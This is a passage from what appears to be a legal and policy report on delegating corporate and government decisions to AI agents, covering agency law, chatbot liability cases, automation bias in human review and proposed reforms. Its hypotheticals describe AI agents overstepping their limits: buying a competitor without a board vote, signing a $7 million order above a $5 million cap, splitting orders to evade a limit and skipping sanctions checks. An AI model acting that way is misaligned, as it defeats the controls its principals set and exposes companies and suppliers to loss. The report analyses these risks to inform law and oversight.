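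A merger is the easiest case, because the statute requires the directors themselves to approve the agreement. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, some major transactions also need the stockholders' consent. In *Jackson v. Turnbull* (1994), the Court of Chancery held a merger void because the board had let others set the price. A board could more easily defend letting an AI agent negotiate the price within a range the directors had approved than letting the agent set the price itself.

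A company that simply buys shares or assets has no such specific rule to follow. Many boards let executives make small acquisitions within a budget, and *Grimes* treats an informed decision to delegate as a business judgment. A board that lets an AI agent make these purchases could argue that it has done the same. The main weakness of this argument is that an AI agent, unlike an executive, owes the company no duties. The argument is more persuasive when the directors have set the criteria, can stop the agent at any time and have made a named officer responsible for it. It is also more persuasive when the purchase is small relative to the company. A $5 million purchase is 0.05% of the value of a $10 billion company, but it is a quarter of the value of a $20 million company and would be hard to call routine there.

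Suppose the agent exceeds its authority by buying a competitor for $300 million without a board vote. After the Moelis appeal, a court would probably treat the purchase as voidable rather than void, because the board could lawfully have approved it. If so, the directors could approve it afterwards, and a stockholder who waited years to sue might be too late. (Whether the seller can hold the company to the deal in the meantime depends on the law of authority.) The same reasoning casts doubt on *Jackson*, although no court has overruled it.

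The directors' own money is fairly safe, because most Delaware companies have a charter term that protects directors from paying damages for carelessness. The legislature has allowed such terms since shortly after *Van Gorkom*, but they do not cover bad faith. If the internal auditor reports in March that the agent has skipped the sanctions check on four targets, and the board lets the agent keep skipping it through the summer, the directors lose this protection, which is their best defence.

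The board can get most of the benefit with much less risk. The AI agent can search for acquisition targets, value them and draft the contracts. The chief financial officer tests its valuations against past deals and presents them under her own name, and the directors vote on every large purchase. If the agent finds six serious targets a year, the directors have only six extra votes to take.

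## When an AI agent's acts bind the company

The limits on AI agents are looser in everyday trade than in the boardroom. No statute reserves supply contracts for directors. A supplier that receives a signed order rarely knows what the buyer's board has authorised, and the law doesn't normally expect it to find out. If a company could disown whatever its employees signed, it would keep the profitable contracts and drop the rest, as Desai and Riedl point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025). Nobody could then safely rely on an employee's signature.

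Governments get more protection than companies from their employees' mistakes. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court let a federal crop insurer refuse to pay Idaho farmers for lost wheat because a regulation excluded the crop, although the insurer's local agent had told them the policy covered it. A private insurer would often have had to pay, but the Court held that people who deal with the government take the risk that its agent has exceeded his authority.

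### Actual and apparent authority

The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets out the basic rules in its *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006). The Restatement summarizes the common law. It is not a statute, but American courts often follow it.

A legal agent has actual authority for an act if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to do it. This authority covers details the principal never mentioned. In an example from Desai and Riedl, a boss hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m., says it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and picks up the phone. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although the Postal Service would have charged $75. The assistant probably had authority to choose the more expensive service, given the hurry and the lack of instructions about how to send the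 document.

Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal, and the belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations", meaning the principal's words or conduct. Suppose a company appoints a purchasing manager, pays for everything she orders, and privately forbids her to spend more than $50,000 at a time. A supplier who hasn't heard of the limit can probably enforce a $60,000 order. But a fraudster cannot create apparent authority by printing business cards with the company's name, because the company has done nothing to make anyone believe him.

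### The AI agent as an instrument

The Restatement requires a legal agent to be a person and treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Kolt reports an apparent consensus that AI agents therefore do not qualify as legal agents. Agency also requires both sides to consent, which software cannot do. The test for actual authority also fits software badly, because it depends on what the legal agent reasonably believed.

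Some scholars would still treat AI agents as "constructive agents". Others object that the relationship would hardly resemble agency, or that agency law would add complications when an algorithm does something unexpected. Kolt suggests a possible compromise in which the case for using agency law grows stronger as the AI agent becomes more autonomous.

A company gains little by proving that its AI agent is not a legal agent. If the software is only an instrument, any order it places is the company's own, just as a signature made with the company's rubber stamp would be.

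### Contracts that no human has read

American statutes on electronic commerce take the same approach. Nearly every state, including Delaware, has enacted a version of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law drafted by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" (programs that act without human review) can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* repeats the rule word for word. Although these programs are called agents, the Uniform Act's official comments describe them as tools.

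The comments also address the objection that defeated the taxpayer in *Pintarich*, that no human had reached a conclusion. For contracts, the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". If a company's computer orders more goods whenever stocks run low, each order is the company's act, even if nobody there knows about it yet.

In 1999 the drafters were mainly thinking of programs that follow fixed instructions, but they also foresaw software that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to interpret the definition to cover it. An AI agent built on a language model probably meets the definition, because the test is whether a human reviews the program's actions, not how the program works.

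The Act stops a company from arguing that there is no contract because no human was involved, but it leaves most questions about authority and mistake to other law. One special rule helps a human who makes an error while dealing with the other side's program, for example by typing 1,000 instead of 100. She can cancel if the program gave her no chance to correct the error, she reports it promptly, and she has not benefited from the goods. A company whose own AI agent orders 1,000 instead of 100 cannot use that rule and must usually rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

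### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned who was responsible for a chatbot's false statement. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It said customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and then applied for the reduction. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

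Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

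The tribunal decided the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, which compensates people who reasonably rely on a careless false statement. It did not hold that the chatbot had changed the terms of the ticket. The distinction could matter in a larger deal, because contract damages usually cover the profit a party expected, while damages for misrepresentation usually cover only what it lost by relying on the statement. Decisions by tribunals of this kind also carry little weight as precedent. The law academic Hedley (2024) called this one a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis in a mailing-list post titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*.

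A customer who wants to enforce a chatbot's promise as a contract could argue that the chatbot had apparent authority. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies that doctrine to a shop whose chatbot gave a customer an invalid discount code. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, and the dispute went no further. The article focuses on what the business led customers to believe about the chatbot, regardless of its private instructions. That approach is convincing for routine answers in an official help window, but a shop would probably dispute an 80% discount that a customer spent an hour coaxing out of the chatbot.

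### Ether at 250 times its price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with a much larger mistake and two programs instead of one. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the orders that kept its market active. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those orders, and over six days the exchange almost ran out of them. Its software then flagged two customers who had borrowed the currency ether as unable to cover their loans, and bought ether for them at the best price available.

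B2C2, a trading firm, was one of the remaining sellers. Its program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether whenever it lacked market data, although the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

All the judges accepted that the programs had formed contracts. Quoine's main defence was that the buyers had made a mistake about the price. A party who knows of such a mistake generally can't enforce the contract, but no human at either firm had known of the trades when they happened. The majority therefore looked at what Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who wrote its program, had known. The program always gave the same output for the same input, so his choices determined what it would do. The majority asked whether, at any point up to the trades,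 he had known or should have known that only someone acting by mistake would accept his price, and whether he had tried to exploit such a mistake.

Boonen passed this test because he had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and protect his firm, and had not foreseen the chain of failures at Quoine. The majority also thought the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. Quoine had therefore broken its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling the trades.

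Jonathan Mance, the only judge who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought if she had known about the trades. Boonen had emailed Quoine the morning after the trades about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought the law should undo such contracts when that would harm no one who had relied on them.

The majority's test gives traders more certainty, but it is hard to apply to an AI agent built on a language model. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers systems that may respond differently to the same input. The programmers of such a system may work for a developer that has never heard of the deal, and possibly nobody chose the price in advance. The majority also referred to the knowledge of the person running the program. If a purchasing manager sees that her AI agent is accepting obviously mistaken prices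 and lets it continue for two days, a court should take her knowledge into account. Where nobody was in her position, Mance's test is more useful.

### The Amazon case of 2026

In the best-known recent American case about shopping by AI agents, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI agent that can use a customer's Amazon account. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop, but did not decide when an AI agent's purchases are binding. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, on the judge's reasoning, a customer's permission might not be enough once Amazon had objected.

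The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, disagreed in August. It held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the federal and Californian laws against unauthorised computer access, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court sent the case back. Shops can still try to enforce their terms of service or bring other contract and tort claims, according to Ballard Spahr (2026).

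The ruling therefore left two basic questions open. FBT Gibbons' *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* asks whether an AI agent's click binds its user, and who pays if the agent exceeds its instructions. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* sensibly approaches them by asking whether the user's earlier delegation and the agent's later conduct together amount to assent. Both questions arise in Case B.

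### A $7 million order with a $5 million limit

Suppose the AI agent in Case B, which may sign supply contracts of up to $5 million, signs one to buy $7 million of steel. The board never authorised a contract that large, so whether it binds the company depends mainly on what the supplier knew and what the company had led the supplier to believe.

| What the supplier had seen | Does the contract bind the company? |
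|---|---|
| The company introduced the AI agent as its buyer and mentioned no limit | Probably, for the full $7 million |
| The company's purchasing terms stated the $5 million limit | No, unless the company approves the contract later |
| A manager had countersigned every earlier order above $5 million | Probably not, because the supplier should have asked |
| The order came from an AI agent that the company had never mentioned | Uncertain |

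The two theories give different results in the last row. By analogy with apparent authority, the company is not liable, because it did nothing to make the supplier trust this AI agent. If the AI agent is an instrument, the order is the company's own, and the company is liable even though it did nothing to create that trust. The supplier would have a good case on either theory if the order carried the company's digital signature, since a company that gives software the means to sign invites others to rely on what the software signs.

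The price can also put the supplier on notice. If the steel was worth $700,000, the supplier had reason to suspect a misplaced decimal point, and the company could try to escape the contract on the ground of mistake. A fair price would not raise that suspicion, even if the order was larger than the board wanted.

An AI agent might also place two orders of $3.5 million on the same day. Each is within the limit, so the company would find it hard to deny that the agent had authority unless its instructions also capped the total. If the supplier suggested splitting the order, a court could infer that the supplier knew about the limit and was helping the agent get around it.

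The managers' response can also bind the company. If they learn of the unauthorised contract and knowingly accept the steel, they have ratified it, and the company must pay. If they say nothing while the supplier spends money on the order, the company may lose the right to object. They should tell the supplier that the contract was unauthorised as soon as they find out.

### Who pays for the mistake

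Suppose the contract binds the company, but the company refuses the steel. If the supplier resells it for $6.2 million, it can claim roughly the $800,000 difference plus its costs. The company will then look for someone else to bear the loss. It could sue a human buyer for breaching her duty to stay within her authority, but it cannot sue an AI agent.

The company could instead try to recover its loss from the vendor. Desai and Riedl expect vendors' terms of service to disclaim perfect operation, as software terms usually do. The company may therefore recover little unless it negotiated a stronger promise, such as a warranty that the system would block any order above $5 million. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees gaps in liability, especially for AI model developers.

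A vendor can at least be a legal agent, because it is a company. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), in which a federal court in California allowed a claim that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. But that argument was for outsiders complaining about the screening, and it would not necessarily help a customer whose contract with the vendor excludes liability.

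If the steel contract does not bind the company, the supplier normally bears its own loss, which might include $300,000 spent preparing the order. A supplier can usually sue a human buyer who claimed authority she lacked, but here no person made that claim. The supplier could instead argue that the company carelessly let it believe the AI agent had authority, much as Air Canada carelessly let its chatbot misinform a customer. That argument would fail if the supplier knew about the limit, because its reliance would be unreasonable.

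### Can software enforce the limit better?

Desai and Riedl argue that lawyers should worry less about adapting agency law to AI agents, because software can enforce limits more firmly than the law does against people. A human buyer can ignore a $5 million limit, and the company can only punish her afterwards. An AI agent has to place its orders through an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that one program accepts from another. The API can reject every order above $5 million, regardless of why the agent placed it. The supplier can also learn through the API whom the agent represents and how much it may spend.

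Kolt argues that the usual ways of controlling agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) might not work on AI agents that act very quickly, at great scale, and for reasons nobody can interpret. An API limit avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on the agent's motives, but it works best for a simple price cap. A three-year contract at $4 million a year could pass a check on annual spending while committing the company to $12 million, and a promise to compensate the supplier for its losses might not contain any number.

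Software permissions also do not determine who pays. Blycha and colleagues argue that current technical protocols can show that a system gave an AI agent access, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly granted its authority. In Case B, the AI agent signed for $7 million, so the software limit must have been missing or have failed. Proof that the company had installed a limit would not help it against a supplier that had never seen one, but might help it in a claim against the vendor.

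A permission can even expose the company to orders its board never authorized. Suppose the board sets the limit at $5 million, but the IT department issues a signing key valid up to $10 million. A supplier that checks the key has good reason to trust a $7 million order. The company is much safer if the supplier can see the correct limit on every order, as proposals for recorded mandates would require. Then, even if the software fails to block a $7 million order, the supplier cannot reasonably believe the AI agent had authority to place it.

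### Binding the company and obeying the board's duties

A contract can bind the company even if the board was not entitled to let an AI agent sign it. The supplier's claim depends largely on what the supplier could reasonably believe. Whether the board acted properly depends on whether the directors abdicated their role and whether they supervised what they delegated.

Whether the directors breached their duties does not determine whether a contract binds the company. If the directors set a sensible limit, told every supplier about it and checked the AI agent's orders each week, they probably acted properly, but the $7 million contract would not bind the company. If they gave the agent the whole purchasing budget and deliberately ignored warnings about it, they may have breached their duties, but innocent suppliers could still enforce its contracts. Stockholders could then sue the directors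 over those contracts, and the directors could not defend themselves by arguing that the suppliers had been entitled to their money.

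## Making human review a real decision

In both test cases, the simplest way to satisfy most of the legal rules is to have a person sign. If a caseworker approves each termination, the vendor's AI agent only makes recommendations, and under *Consumers' Research* it hardly matters how readily she approves them. A board that votes on every acquisition formally keeps its power, even if it always votes as the AI agent suggests. Some courts examine how the decision was actually made, as the EU judges did in the SCHUFA case, but many will not. Whether a person really decides therefore depends mostly on how the agency or company sets up the reviewer's job.

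### What a reviewer needs

Laws that require human review rarely explain what it involves. Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and only seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines that word precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information herself.

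For a signature to count as a decision, the reviewer first needs the authority to refuse. The acting chair of NEH had that authority by statute, but DOGE overruled him when he tried to use it. A caseworker can lose hers less visibly if her manager counts the files she closes each day and every refusal takes an extra half hour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that overriding a system should not hurt a reviewer's career.

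The caseworker also needs to see the evidence itself. If the AI agent's summary leaves out a doctor's letter and she sees only the summary, she has no reason to disagree with it. She also needs time to read the evidence. An official who approves 400 recommendations in a 7.5-hour day has about 68 seconds for each, without a break. How much time she needs depends on the decision. Twelve minutes might be enough for a benefits file, but DOGE's plan allowed the same time for a proposed federal rule.

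A competent reviewer needs to know both the law and the software. An official who did not know benefits law could have checked every Robodebt calculation, found the arithmetic correct, and missed that the method was unlawful.

The reviewer should record her reasons whether she agrees or disagrees. HUD's SweetREX tool asked for reasons only from officials who disagreed, which made agreeing easier. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar arrangement on 2,784 people, who checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions reports. Half of them had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, and this group rejected fewer figures and missed more mistakes. Their overall accuracy did not suffer, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. But in Case A, accepting a wrong termination is worse than rejecting a correct one, because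 it takes money from someone who is entitled to it.

Finally, a named person must answer for the decision. That person should be the reviewer only if she had a fair chance to get it right. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against making scapegoats of reviewers for failures they could not control. If a manager assigns a caseworker 400 files a day, the manager should answer for the errors the caseworker misses.

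### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Formally approving a decision can take very little time. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of the previous year, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors used software called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which checks whether a treatment matches the patient's diagnosis.

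Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They allege that doctors used its PxDx software to deny claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" even though state law required the doctors to examine each claim, according to the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna called the lawsuit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. Even if most claims never went through the software, that does not explain how a doctor could review each of the others in about a second.

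Cigna won part of the case in March 2025. It filed a sworn statement about the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, and the judge accepted that those three could not sue over PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that, in the same ruling, he found that none of the six had properly stated a claim for denied benefits, but let them try again and allowed other parts of the lawsuit to proceed.

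By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the two sides proposed taking until March 2027 to argue whether the case should cover other patients as a class, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). An earlier order had set the trial for November 30, 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the doctors' approvals were adequate. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

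A short average review time per claim may not be enough to show that a doctor made no real decision. If he studies one type of mismatch carefully and then refuses 5,000 identical claims with one click, he has still made a judgment about that type. Whether that is enough depends on whether the law requires him to consider each patient's case or only the type of mismatch.

### How often reviewers catch mistakes

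Giving reviewers more time and authority does not guarantee that they will notice errors. Green concludes from earlier research that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms the way policies expect. Some people trust algorithms too much. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Others override them badly. American judges have often rejected an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, and have been harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

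Recent experiments mostly support his concern about overtrust, even among professionals. In a 2025 trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases each and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. No group worked without AI, so some of that gap may reflect the lack of good advice on those cases rather than harm from the bad advice.

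*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports on pathologists who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold. These switches corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38, so on this measure the pathologists would have done slightly better without the AI. Time pressure made these new errors larger but not more common.

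Those 38 errors are about 7% of all the assessments, including those in which the AI was right. The failure rate is much higher if one counts only cases with wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest.

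How often reviewers catch a mistake also depends on its type. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures but only 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding the rules of the task. A caseworker may notice a wrong date of birth but miss that the AI agent has misread the legal definition of "unable to work".

Explaining an AI's advice may not help reviewers catch its mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw only the AI's label gave a wrong answer 66% of the time when the label was wrong, and adding the AI's written reasoning increased these errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that richer presentations of advice did not help people tell good advice from bad. Participants followed 67.8% of correct advice with one version of the interface and 77.4% with another, but the share of wrong advice they rejected fell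 from 43.8% to 35.4%. An AI agent that attaches a fluent page of reasons to every termination could therefore make caseworkers agree more often without making them better at spotting mistakes.

Warnings may not be enough either. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants. Some received advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others from one that used both. The researchers warned the second group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but this group followed the advice as often as the first. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

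Organisations make failure more likely when they add a human without deciding what her role is. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish several roles, such as correcting errors, giving reasons, respecting the dignity of the person affected, slowing the process down and taking the blame. A caseworker who is there to comfort claimants needs time on the phone, while one who is there to catch errors needs the file and a quiet room. If the agency provides neither, her role is probably to take the blame. Crootof, Kaminski and Price use the term "MABA-MABA trap" (for "men are better at, machines are better at") for the assumption that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both.

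### Reviews that helped

The evidence does not support giving up on human review. The best example is from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial covering 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate, and for a random share of the reports they could also look up a risk score from 1 to 20. When the score was available, children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

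The workers knew about the latest allegation, which was not in the algorithm's data, and they did not simply follow the score. Their notes suggest that the score led them to discuss what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the algorithm would have alone. This estimate is less certain than the fall in injuries, because legal and practical obstacles kept them from testing the algorithm without humans.

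Specialist knowledge can also help reviewers catch errors. In a trial of AMIE, Google's medical language model, general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that they identified most of its hallucinations, and that cardiologists using AMIE made fewer errors overall.

Many of the discouraging results come from people with little reason to try hard. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that studies of experts doing their usual work found weak or no evidence of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. But radiologists and pathologists are experts too, so expertise alone is not enough to prevent this bias.

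*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) suggests that training may help people resist wrong advice from an AI. In an aircraft identification task, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. But the cadets were also better at the task, with 77% accuracy in practice rounds against 52% for the public. They may have switched less often because they knew what the aircraft looked like, rather than because of what West Point had taught them about AI.

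For the benefits agency, the child protection trial suggests giving caseworkers information the AI agent lacks, for example from a phone call to the claimant. The agency could also have caseworkers record their own view before they see the AI's proposal. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) goes further and recommends combining human and AI judgments made independently. The agency can then count agreement as a real second opinion and take another look at the files where the two disagree.

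### The workload in Case A

The agency needed about 1,670 hours a month to review 10,000 terminations at the ten minutes per file assumed earlier. Adding two minutes per file for writing down reasons raises the total to 2,000 hours a month, the work of about 13 reviewers at 150 hours each.

Suppose 4% of the AI agent's terminations are wrong and the reviewers catch half of those. The reviewers save 200 people from losing their payments, and another 200 wrong decisions stand. These results depend heavily on the assumed error rate and the share of errors the reviewers catch.

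| Share of terminations that are wrong | Wrong decisions left if reviewers catch 25% | If they catch 50% | If they catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75 | 50 | 20 |
| 4% | 300 | 200 | 80 |
| 10% | 750 | 500 | 200 |

Cutting the AI agent's error rate from 4% to 2% would prevent as many errors as all 13 reviewers do at a 50% catch rate. An agency would be wise to do both, but a lower error rate would probably also lower the catch rate. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people miss more errors when a system is consistently very accurate. A reviewer whose files contain one mistake in 100 may stop expecting any, so she might catch fewer than half of them.

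Other arrangements can take less reviewer time. The next table keeps the 4% error rate and adds these assumptions. For targeted review, the agency picks out 2,000 difficult files that contain 70% of the mistakes, and reviewers spend 24 minutes on each file and catch 70% of the mistakes in them. For review on appeal, a quarter of the people who wrongly lost their payments appeal, along with 5% of those who rightly lost them. Each appeal takes an hour, and reviewers correct 80% of the mistakes in the appealed cases.

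| Method | Hours a month | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every file | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Review 1,000 files at random | 200 | 20 | 380 |
| Review the 2,000 difficult files | 800 | 196 | 204 |
| Review only on appeal | 580 | 80 | 320 |

Targeted review looks like the best trade-off, but it depends on knowing in advance which cases are difficult. An AI agent that has missed a doctor's letter may report that a difficult case is simple.

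Reviewing a random sample corrects few mistakes directly and is more useful for measuring how many there are. If experts closely study 1,000 of 10,000 files, they can estimate a 4% error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. Ordinary reviewers who miss half the mistakes would report about 2%, and the agency would think its system makes half as many mistakes as it does. The review can also expose a recurring fault, which the agency can then look for in the other 9,000 files.

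In this example, appeals correct more mistakes than the random sample does, but they take nearly three times as many hours and still leave most mistakes uncorrected. Green points out that appeals depend on people asking for them after the harm has begun, and that many lack the knowledge or means to do so. Of the 400 people who wrongly lost their payments, 300 never appeal.

All three cheaper methods also let the AI agent decide most cases alone, so the agency would need a clear legal basis for them. Without one, the agency could have a person decide every case but spend more time on the difficult ones. Spending five minutes on each of 8,000 simple files and 40 minutes on each of 2,000 difficult ones would also take 2,000 hours.

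### What an auditor can measure

An auditor who suspects rubber-stamping can look for several signs in the agency's records.

| Sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Reviewers spend seconds on each case | Checking an age limit takes seconds, while a file can stay open through lunch |
| Reviewers almost never override the AI | The AI may almost never be wrong |
| The recorded reasons are identical | Similar cases deserve similar reasons, and an AI can vary the wording of reasons that nobody thought about |
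| Many appeals succeed | People who appeal may have unusually strong cases |
| A second reviewer, who has not seen the AI's proposal, often disagrees | Careful officials also disagree about hard cases |

Time per case is most useful at the extremes. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a longer time does not prove that the review was good. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 55 seconds per answer, whether right or wrong.

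The override rate is even easier to misread, because a high rate can come from rejecting correct advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants rejected the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those rejections were of correct advice. They rejected roughly 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. If caseworkers in Case A did the same, they would restore payments to about 155 people who had wrongly lost them and continue about 2,660 payments that should have ended, so more than nine in ten of their overrides would be mistakes. Real caseworkers would probably do better, but an agency that set them a target for overrides could push them in this direction.

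*Beyond AI advice* uses a better measure, which requires reviewers to record their own answer before seeing the AI's. It covers only cases where the two answers differed, and separately tracks how often reviewers switched to the AI's answer when the AI was right and when it was wrong. A good reviewer switches often when the AI is right and seldom when it is wrong. The auditor needs to know the right answers, so the measure works only on files that experts have checked.

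Test files avoid that problem. The auditor could mix 100 invented files with known mistakes into the month's work, along with 100 sound ones so that a reviewer who rejects everything doesn't get a perfect score. If reviewers catch 30 of the mistakes, the agency can estimate the catch rate at roughly 30% instead of assuming 50%. The mistakes should include errors of law and missing evidence, because a test that used only misspelled names would overstate the catch rate.

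These statistics are of little use for assessing the board in Case B, which might vote on only six acquisitions a year. If it approves all six, the AI agent may just have proposed six good ones. An auditor would have to read the minutes and the papers the directors received to see whether anyone questioned a valuation, asked for the target's accounts or sent a proposal back for more work. If the directors approved a $300 million purchase in four minutes without asking a question, the auditor could conclude without an override rate that they had not really reviewed it.

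## Proposed changes to the law

In the United States, an organisation can often satisfy the law with a quick human signature, and few statutes specify whether an AI agent may decide without one. Some proposals would reserve certain decisions for humans, while others would let AI systems decide more, on conditions that range from a disclosure notice to a vote of Congress. Most of these proposals appear only in articles, but a few have reached state legislatures, and Utah is already testing one on patients.

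### A core that nobody may delegate

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Non-Delegable Core" of government decisions that no algorithm may make, however capable it becomes. A decision belongs to the core if it determines fundamental rights, exercises coercive power, has irreversible consequences, or needs moral judgment that nobody could fully specify in advance. Under the proposal, a human must be present in the act of deciding, and supervising the system from a distance or checking its output afterwards is not enough.

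Engin and colleagues argue that someone must bear responsibility for these decisions, meaning that others can punish, remove or overrule that person, and that an AI system cannot bear it. They leave open how good AI decisions can become, but they expect better systems to make the problem worse, because officials find it harder to contradict software that is nearly always right. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum gave a different reason in the 1970s, arguing that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. The proposal by Engin and colleagues would fill a gap in American law, where no doctrine clearly stops Congress from giving a whole category of decisions to software.

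Engin and colleagues answer three objections in the paper. The first is that humans wrote the rules the system follows, so its decisions are really human. They reply that the core consists of cases that rules written in advance do not settle. The second is that another AI system could review the first. They reply that this lengthens the chain but still does not end it with a person who can answer for the result. The third is that a good algorithm can be more consistent than a bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and contest. They concede this, but respond that it improves the output without providing anyone who is accountable for it.

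That last reply is incomplete, because people often answer for decisions they did not make. British ministers answer to Parliament for thousands of decisions they have never seen. A legislature could similarly make a named official answer for every payment an AI agent stops, and dismiss her if more than 2% of those decisions are wrong. The best case for requiring her presence may be more practical, since an official who answers only for an overall error rate has little reason to look at any particular claimant's file.

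The core is also very wide. A decision seems to fall within it by meeting any one of the criteria, and Engin and colleagues give welfare determinations, bail and child protection as examples. If every termination in Case A belongs to the core, a person must decide even the ones that follow from a date of birth. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundary to later work, but a legislature would have to draw it. A workable statute would probably list the decisions a person must make, including whether someone is well enough to work but not whether she has turned 65.

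Part of the proposal by Engin and colleagues would require an institution to watch for patterns across its decisions and have the power to correct them. For example, a system might end one group's payments slightly too often, even though each decision looks reasonable by itself. Few existing rules on human review require such monitoring and correction, which would be useful whether or not a human decides each case.

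### A right to a human decision

A right to a human decision lets the person affected choose whether to insist on one. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR is the best-known version. In 2022 the White House published a non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, under which people could opt out of automated systems "where appropriate". Shany (2023) suggests judging such a new human right by the moral claims behind it, the analysis of the problem it addresses and the breadth of its political support.

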